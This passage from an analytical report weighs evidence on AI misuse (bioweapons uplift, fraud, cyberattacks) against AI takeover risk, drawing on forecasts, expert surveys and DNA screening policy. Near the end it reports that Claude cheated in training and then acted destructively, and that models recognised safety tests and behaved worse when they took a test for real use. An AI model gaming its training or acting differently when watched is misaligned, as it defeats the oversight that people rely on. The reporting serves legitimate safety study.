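The trial had only nine successes, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

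Other measures point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned that analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

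The participants' experience during the study helps explain why the effect was small. The models often made mistakes in the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and novices could not easily spot them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

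A null result for the models of mid-2025 does not rule out an effect from those of late 2026. Models have improved, people have had more practice with them, and some newer tools specialise in biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also tested only novices, and a trained biologist is more likely to notice a wrong answer and ask a better question. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so even a large effect in such a trial would not necessarily mean a similar increase in attacks.

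### What developers say about their own models

Developers had become cautious before the trial began. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A month later, OpenAI said it expected its next generation of models to be able to give novices meaningful help.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the upper one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The upper threshold is about well-funded teams such as state programmes.

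In 2026 Anthropic placed its strongest models above the lower threshold and below the upper one. It called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same judgment on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the upper threshold either, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

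These are a company's judgements of its own products, and a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to find it below the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive evaluations. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for the upper threshold since May. The thresholds also describe what a model could do for somebody, not how likely anybody is to try.

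The best public evidence on who might try to build biological weapons with AI comes from five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. Scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude hid their location and used the model for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Several of the projects had state support. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, so the cases may not be misuse.

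Anthropic's filters worked in one case, confining a researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In two others, they let nearly everything through, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons and these users were experts studying new compounds. Filters also can't detect a scientist's intentions, and Anthropic concluded that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

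### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero, so forecasters have to reason about events that have never happened. Cybersecurity experts, by contrast, can base their estimates on decades of recorded attacks.

The largest attempt to forecast this risk is a 2025 study, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It also asked how their answers would change under various conditions.

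| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If the risk stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3%, compared with 14% if it stayed at 1.5%. Multiplying the difference of 1.2 percentage points a year by 100,000 deaths gives at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, so an unlikely event can justify expensive precautions.

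OpenAI's o3 model had met the condition in the second row by April 2025, although most participants had not expected that until after 2030. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel after o3 had passed the test, using a slightly broader definition of a catastrophe. The median estimate of the yearly risk was still 0.3%, well below the 1.5% that the first panel had forecast for this situation. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results of the laboratory trial. The first panel may have attached too much importance to a test score.

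The first panel's answers were also inconsistent. Its median estimate was lower for an AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a virus than for one that only did well on a test, although the former should be more dangerous. Small differences between these figures therefore mean little.

Individual forecasters disagreed far more. In the second panel's first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. That survey counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, so its figures combine accidents with deliberate attacks, whether or not the attacks depended on AI.

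The forecasts are more useful for comparisons. Experts thought AI could multiply the risk several times, and that safeguards and screening together would remove about 90% of the increase. The 90% figure is a belief, because nobody has tested these measures against an attacker. It also assumes that governments require the most capable models to stay closed, but capable open-weight models are already available.

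### How bad an attack could be

The virus designer Claus Wilke makes the best case for the sceptics in an essay that Belshaw quotes at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that someone might one day kill hundreds or a couple of thousand people with an AI-designed agent, but he is confident that nobody will kill millions that way for at least a few decades. He argues that viruses that kill more of their victims generally spread less easily, and that no AI can overcome this without long, expensive experiments that nobody has done. The laboratory trial also supports the sceptics, since it showed a large gap between getting good answers from an AI and getting results in the lab.

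This is a strong argument against a designed virus ending civilisation, but a weaker one against the event in the forecasts. Wilke describes COVID as close to ideal for causing death on a global scale, and it killed millions. An attacker who copied a known virus would not need to overcome any trade-offs beyond those already resolved in nature.

The case for worry is that giving many more people the ability to carry out a serious attack could matter even if almost all of them are harmless. Suppose that 10,000 people in the world have that ability and one person in a million would want to use it. The expected number of people with both the ability and the desire is then 0.01. If AI raised the number with the ability to 10 million, the expected number with both would be ten. These figures are invented, and the remaining barriers would keep the real increase much smaller. States are a separate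 concern, since Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and those states already have the laboratories and staff.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders asked in private say a fast-spreading pathogen is the AI risk that worries them most. It calls the scenario plausible but not likely. The leaders' agreement shows that their worry is sincere, though most are not biologists.

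The evidence best supports a middle position on how much AI helps people make biological weapons. Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and how natural viruses start epidemics, thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways. But he thinks it cannot invent a wholly new virus or remove the need for biological supplies. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, he says that for one kind of protein design, the share of designs that work rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to half in 2025, so a small team can now do what once took a large one. He also doubts that restricting chatbots will help as much in biology as in cybersecurity, because designers rely on more specialised tools.

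### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

If knowledge is becoming easier to get, it makes sense to guard the materials. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies. Companies that do synthesis screening check who the customer is and compare the order with known dangerous sequences before making the DNA. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight one without safeguards.

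AI can also weaken screening. A team led by Microsoft showed that AI-designed versions of toxic proteins could get past screening software, then helped strengthen it.

Screening in the United States was voluntary until recently. On 5 November 2026 the government announced that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the agency in charge would get enough money to carry it out.

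The policy's main gap is that it doesn't cover people without federal funding, who include nearly anyone likely to attack alone. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the system to them and that such a law has already been drafted. Suppliers may also choose to screen every customer once they have to screen some. The policy doesn't require owners to replace existing DNA-making machines, and it doesn't apply abroad. However, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to American buyers.

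In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. An attacker could still look for a supplier that doesn't, so they also want policies that make it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, notes that people can alter an organism without ordering DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would save lives in natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones.

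## How likely experts and forecasters think each misuse is

People have already committed six of the seven misuses, if a ship's gun shooting down a missile counts as an autonomous weapon. There is no known case of the seventh, a biological attack that depended on AI. Surveys of experts therefore mostly cover how much harm AI will do, and the answers differ widely. One panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21%. Another put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% or less. Much of the gap exists because the panels defined catastrophe differently. Neither was asked directly about AI takeover.

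| Misuse | Has it happened? | How often | Largest known event | AI's share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Yes | Daily | No single case stands out | 14% of targeted business fraud emails in April 2025 | Good on clicks, weak on losses |
| Fraud with cloned voices and faces | Yes | 22,364 complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI | $46 million by one syndicate; $25.6 million from one company | 4% of losses reported to the FBI; 12% of scams in a US survey | Fair, but victims may not notice AI |
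| Sexual images | Yes | About 2% of adults in ten countries say they have been victims | 1.8 to 3.0 million Grok images in under two weeks, some of invented people | All, by definition | Strong on numbers of images, weaker on victims |
| Election fakes | Yes | At least 220 American advertisements in 2026 by 11 October | No national result known to have changed | Little more than 1% of US political advertising | Strong on use, weak on votes |
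| Break-ins | Yes | 832 accounts banned by Anthropic in a year | About 50 organisations targeted by one group | Unknown overall | Strong on ability, weak on added damage |
| Autonomous weapons | Against missiles, yes; against people, unproven | Unknown | No confirmed AI attack on people | Unknown | Strong for ships' guns, weak for the rest |
| Biological weapons | No known case | Never | None | None known | One trial with novices, company tests and forecasts |

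AI's share means the share that involved AI. The frequencies are hard to compare because they come from different kinds of records, such as complaints, surveys and account bans. The evidence is thinnest for biological weapons, where a single event could do the most harm.

### What 272 specialists expect by 2030

The broadest comparison of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and surveyed them from September to November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and the written reasons behind them, and could then revise their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

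The researchers, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the 24 categories of risk that Slattery and colleagues had drawn up. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The main scenario assumed that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, without new measures against AI risks. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defines the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

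| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover of a country |
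| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global collapse of democracy |

When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it by the most severe one. A loss of $100 billion is therefore catastrophic even if nobody dies. On this scale, the theft from Arup was substantial, the strike on the school in Minab was severe, and most recent election fakes would be minor or negligible.

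On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The 95% confidence interval, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't measure how accurate such experts are.

This category includes break-ins, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, so the 21.0% can't be split among them. Phishing, cloned voices and sexual images mostly come under fraud and scams, and election fakes under disinformation.

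Saeri and colleagues plot the full distributions for fraud and for disinformation but print exact percentages only for the five risks with the highest average severity. Neither is among those five, so the average severity of each was at most 3.44 out of 5. The experts still gave each at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even in a scenario with practical countermeasures.

MIT defines the fifth risk on the list, "false information", as AI systems misleading people inadvertently, such as when a chatbot gets a medical fact wrong. Its 12.8% chance of catastrophe is therefore not an estimate of disinformation or any other misuse.

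The average severity is less informative than it looks. To calculate it, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the levels from 1 to 5, multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results:

1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49, with a 21.0% chance of catastrophe, while false information scored almost the same, 3.44, with a 12.8% chance. The formula treats every step between severity levels as equal, although financial losses grow roughly a hundredfold at most steps. A risk that is certain to be substantial therefore scores 3, the same as a risk with even chances of being negligible or catastrophic. The certain risk costs at most $100 million, but the uncertain one has an expected cost of at least $50 billion.

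The experts spread much of their probability across the substantial, severe and catastrophic levels. Saeri and colleagues think this suggests uncertainty "about the magnitude of harm rather than its occurrence". That supports the view that some harm from misuse is near-certain. But the remark covers all the risks in the study, including environmental damage and misaligned AI, so it does not distinguish misuse from the other risks.

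AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals or values, is the category closest to takeover. Experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at about 17%, which Saeri and colleagues report that countermeasures would lower to 9%. The four-point gap between the 17% estimate and the one for weapons and cyberattacks is small compared with the uncertainty in either. The two estimates also came from different groups, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know well. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment.

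Every expert was asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8%, and 22.1% picked disinformation. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices. However, concern is a looser measure than probability, and no risk came close to being picked by a majority.

### What forecasters expect by 2031 and beyond

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its main figures are medians, so about half of each group gave a higher answer and half a lower one.

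The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying those chances by the experts' 62% gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

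These figures include accidents as well as misuse. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

A lot also depends on what counts as AI-driven. The school strike in Minab, which killed about 120 children, happened before the survey. If investigators found that AI was the main cause, an event of this size would already have taken place.

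For other questions, the panel considered two scenarios for 2030. If progress is slow, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and if it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
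| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population, now over 800 million people, dies within five years. Rapid progress makes one five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before one this large could happen.

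Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some forecasters gave AI a high share because they thought it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe. On that view, a world war in which both sides used AI might count as AI-related even if they would have fought it anyway. Others saw dangers such as war as large risks independent of AI.

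The cybercrime forecasts cover all losses reported to the FBI, whether or not AI played a part, so the difference between the two columns is more useful than either total. Experts expected rapid progress to add about $24 billion, or 52%, to losses in 2031. Many thought the main reasons would be deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages.

Even the median forecast for rapid progress, $70 billion in 2031, implies that losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and if they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031. But the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more if progress is rapid.

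The panel also considered state repression. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of them would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Experts who expected more countries to become authoritarian argued that AI strengthens surveillance and censorship tools.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

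The second panel gave a much lower chance of a catastrophe by 2030 than the first, largely because its threshold was higher. The forecasters were thinking of more than 800 million deaths, while the Delphi experts set their threshold at 1 million deaths or a $100 billion loss. But the thresholds don't explain the whole difference. The forecasters' answers also imply a chance of about 16% by 2031 for an AI-driven event of any kind that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That is lower than the Delphi experts' 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though it should be higher, because the threshold is much easier to reach and accidents count too.

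One likely reason is that the forecasters had to imagine a single event, whereas the Delphi question asked about harm over five years and left open whether to add up many small losses. At least one expert clearly added them up, writing in a comment on fraud that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The threshold was $100 billion, and the lower figure seems to come from spreading it over five years. A comment on false information supports this reading, because it mentions both $20 billion and "$100B in 5 years". The $20 billion figure also appears in comments on cyberattacks and discrimination. Saeri and colleagues published the comments anonymously, so they may all come from one person.

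The severity category of a misuse can depend on whether losses are counted for a single event or added up over time. If the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI stayed at their 2025 level, they would total more than $100 billion within five years, enough to count as catastrophic. The losses that victims linked to AI would total about $4.5 billion over those five years, which counts as severe. The $25.6 million theft from Arup, taken alone, counts only as substantial.

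Another expert imagined criminals manipulating someone with access to a hospital, power grid or water system, and put the chance of severe harm from fraud at 5%. The expert who wrote about $20 billion a year believed that fraud had already passed the level above. The two may not disagree much about how common AI fraud is, because they had different harms in mind.

Another difference is that the Delphi percentages are means, which a minority with very high estimates can pull up, while the forecasting panel used medians. If a quarter of a panel adds up yearly losses and puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, and everyone else puts it at 1%, the mean is about 21% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so medians might have been quite different.

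The Delphi definition is also broader. A total surveillance state or authoritarian rule that nobody can end counts as catastrophic, even without deaths or financial losses. An expert who worries about AI-assisted repression could therefore give a high probability without expecting anything that the forecasters would have counted.

The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk who chose to take part. The researchers approached 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be more worried than other experts, especially about the risks they study. They also cite research showing that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. That tendency doesn't seem to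 apply to smaller disasters, since the second panel's superforecasters thought an event with 50 deaths was more likely than its experts did.

### The chance of AI takeover

The Delphi study's 17% for misalignment is a poor estimate of the chance of takeover, because the category covers any AI system that acts against the goals of its designers or users. A trading program that lost $100 billion by exploiting a flaw in its instructions would be a catastrophe from misalignment, but people would still be in charge afterwards.

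The forecasting panel's estimates are more useful because they put an upper limit on the probability of a takeover that kills more than 10% of people. Such a takeover would be one kind of AI-related catastrophe, along with wars and epidemics that AI helped to cause, so the median expert's estimate for it should be no higher than 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid, or 0.08% and 2% if it is slow. The panel did not consider a takeover that left most people alive, so these limits do not apply to one.

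Older surveys asked about loss of control more directly. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated the chance, with no deadline, that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 10% and their mean about 19%. Others answered the same question about AI advances in general, and their median was 5%. The general question includes every case that the narrower one does, so its median should have been at least as high, but the narrower wording apparently doubled the estimate.

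In 2022, specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in which forecasters tried to change each other's minds, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates from such tournaments of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe that kills over 800 million people by 2030. The 2026 panel's figure for slow progress falls within that range, and its figure for rapid progress is about three times the upper end.

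These surveys do not show that misuse is more likely than takeover when both must cause equally large harm. Of these surveys, only the Delphi study applies the same threshold to both kinds of risk, and there the gap shrinks to 21% for misuse against 17% for misalignment. Misalignment is much broader than takeover, so the gap between misuse and takeover may be wider, but nobody has measured it.

### Problems with such estimates

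In the studies of biological risk, one group of forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to match expert virologists on a test, while another expected novices with AI to do better in the laboratory than they did. If both errors are common, forecasts of harm could be too low or too high.

The experts' estimates may also include harm that would occur without AI. In a comment on biased AI systems, a Delphi participant asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI, which the study's question did not specify. Cyberattacks do great damage without AI, so an expert who counted all the harm would give a much higher figure than one who counted only what AI added.

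The researchers warn against adding up the separate risks. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the categories overlap and the risks are not independent. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But if all 18 probabilities described the same few disasters, that chance could be close to 10%.

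Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. That is a good reason to take the estimates seriously, but those industries can calculate their risks from long records of failures and near misses, while Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of expert belief. They also note that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, another author, Peter Slattery, says the team claims only that experts think these risks deserve attention now, not that they will definitely happen.

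The cybercrime forecasts will be the easiest to check, because the FBI's report for 2026 will show whether losses were closer to $25 billion or $31 billion. To test the forecasts about misuse, researchers would need to ask about each kind of misuse separately, with a single threshold and a date a few years away. For example, they might ask whether an AI-assisted break-in will cause more than $1 billion of damage by the end of 2028, and specify who would decide whether AI was responsible.

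## Whether misuse is easier to reduce than AI takeover

A government deciding how to divide its spending between misuse and takeover needs to know how much the money would reduce each risk, as well as how likely each is. Common misuses such as fraud look easier to reduce than takeover, because they happen often enough for people to test defences and improve them. But technical fixes can't remove a criminal's intentions, and no company can recall an open-weight model. A technical solution used by a few developers might prevent takeover, though there may be no chance to correct a mistake, and experts disagree about how great the danger is. In one survey that covered both kinds of risk, experts expected countermeasures to cut each by a little under half, but nobody asked them what the countermeasures would cost.

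### Learning from repeated harm

Suppose a bank has 2 million customers and fraudsters steal from 1 in 1,000 of them each year. The bank shows a new warning to a random half of its customers. If 1,000 people in the unwarned half lose money and 800 in the warned half do, the warning almost certainly works, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 90. The bank learns this within a year and can then try a better warning.

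This method fails for rare disasters. If a disaster has the same chance of happening every year, we would need about 300 years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is below 1%. Nobody can test a defence against takeover or an engineered epidemic that way. Fraud, phishing and fake sexual images are easier to learn from than takeover, but biological weapons are not.

Existing institutions also deal with common misuses. Police can ask a bank to freeze stolen money, and courts can convict the thief. No institution has comparable experience stopping an AI system that resists control.

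The history of computer security supports this optimism. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, regard AI as a normal technology that people can adapt to as they did to the internet. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they write that worms, programs that spread themselves between computers, once did billions of dollars of damage, and that 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. The response was to pay people for reporting flaws, make browsers and operating systems safer, and fix software faster, while access to computers stayed open. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match were free to download, and they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

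Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the damage. Society was able to learn from computer worms because no single worm was a catastrophe, but an epidemic might kill millions of people before society could learn from it.

### Why misuse is hard to stamp out

A criminal's request to a model often looks the same as an honest one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a marketing team might take the same early steps as a phishing attacker, such as researching people online and writing messages to them. The harm comes from how the attacker's own software combines these steps, which isn't visible to the model. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They want the main defences to be "downstream" of the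 model, in places such as mail filters, browsers and the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Their argument is convincing for phishing but weaker for biological weapons, where few honest users need the most dangerous answers. Refusals can still block legitimate questions, as when Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at the launch of Fable 5. Defences outside the model also have gaps. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Amodei supports compulsory screening of DNA orders but regards it as a complement to safeguards on models.

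Solving the technical problem behind takeover would not stop misuse, because a model that does what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, whether or not it escapes their control. He thinks much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. That is plausible, since a model that follows instructions reliably is also more useful to an attacker.

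Attackers also adapt to defences. The Russian spies that Anthropic described in 2026 had AI agents rewrite their malware whenever security products began to detect it. A defence that does well in a trial may do worse a year later, so the bank in the example would have to keep testing its defences.

According to Egypt Independent, Geoffrey Hinton said at a 2026 conference in Las Vegas that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. This is true when a single success does most of the damage, as in an epidemic or a break-in at a power company. It doesn't apply to fraud, because each theft a bank prevents saves somebody money, even if many others succeed.

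Some of the attackers are governments. Hinton told Zhao that countries cooperate when their interests are aligned, but that their interests are "anti-aligned" over cyberattacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons, so he sees no way that they will cooperate on these. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have gone much as he would expect. He is more hopeful about viruses, because neither the United States nor China wants to make it easy to create new ones. Amodei, who is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, also sees some chance of cooperation on viruses. But a government can want to stop terrorists from making a virus and still keep its own biological weapons programme.

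### What AI companies can stop

Companies that run their own models can filter requests and answers, ban accounts, and choose who gets a new model first. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are among the most determined efforts. Amodei writes that users can trick any model into breaking its rules, so since mid-2025 Anthropic has used a separate program to detect and block answers related to these weapons. He says the filters generally hold up well against sophisticated attempts to get round them. They account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. When he wrote, companies had no obligation to keep such filters, and he feared that competitors would remove theirs to save money.

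The evidence in Anthropic's threat reports is more mixed. The biology filters did little to stop some expert users, and the spies of 2025 got past Claude's safeguards for a time. But the hackers in the September 2026 reports used models weaker than Anthropic's strongest, which suggests that stricter safeguards push attackers towards weaker tools.

Account bans don't show how far misuse has fallen, because nobody knows how many attackers the companies miss. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity in the year to March 2026. If it caught half of the offending accounts, it missed another 832, but if it caught one in ten, it missed about 7,500. A banned user can also open a new account, buy illegally resold access or switch to another model. Bans are still useful because they interrupt attacks, and the investigations behind them can help other defenders.

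Open-weight models limit how effective all of these measures can be. Educated Guesswork, a computer security site, rates safeguards as "modestly effective" for models that companies host themselves, but says it is impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open models. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

Staged release gives selected defenders a model before the public, so that they have time to fix flaws in their software. Suppose defenders with early access find and fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. A three-month head start would remove 27% of the flaws, and a six-month head start would remove 47%. A hospital that installs no updates in that time would gain nothing. Project Glasswing, for example, gives selected organisations early access to a strong Anthropic model. Kapoor and Narayanan consider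 such schemes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need help.

A head start helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Amodei thinks cyber defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with attackers if they invest enough. But a virus spreads by itself, while doctors have to detect it, develop a vaccine and organise treatment for large numbers of people, so much of the harm would come before the response.

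Governments can also restrict closed models quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. But such an order could not have recalled an open-weight model.

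### Whether a few developers could prevent takeover

Only a few companies train the most powerful models. If one of them found a reliable way to keep such models under control, the others could copy it. That could reduce the risk of AI takeover without changing the behaviour of millions of criminals.

Hinton expects governments to help prevent an AI takeover, because none of them wants one. He suggested to Zhao that each country set up a research institute with access to its own most capable AI. The institutes would test ways to make an AI not want to take control, then share what worked without revealing how their models were built. He thinks this is possible because such methods are more or less independent of what makes an AI smarter.

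However, Hinton does not expect countries to cooperate on making AI smarter, because each wants to have the smartest. A government could want to prevent takeover and still cut its safety tests short for fear of falling behind. His proposal also depends on a method nobody has found yet.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI systems will inevitably seek power, but considers the risk real because their behaviour is unpredictable and hard to control. He proposes better training methods, research into what happens inside models, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and laws that start by requiring transparency. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively, but concedes that the least responsible developers can endanger everyone, however careful the best ones are. He runs a company that sells AI, which gives him an incentive to believe the risk is manageable.

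Researchers can already correct some failures. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training exercises. The model cheated anyway and then behaved destructively in other ways. When Anthropic instead invited it to cheat in the exercises, the destructive behaviour stopped.

It is harder to know whether such corrections reduce the risk of takeover. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its safety tests as tests. In another experiment, researchers altered a model's internals so that it would treat a test as real use, and it behaved worse. A better test score can therefore mean either that a model is safer or that it has become better at recognising tests. Fraud losses are also a poor measure, but bank customers do not commit less fraud just because the bank is measuring its losses.

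Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that gradual correction can work. In their 2025 book, they argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Soares argues that people get no retries with superintelligence, because if the first system clever enough to take over wants to, nobody will be left in a position to fix it. He thinks alignment is nearly impossible at present and calls for an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

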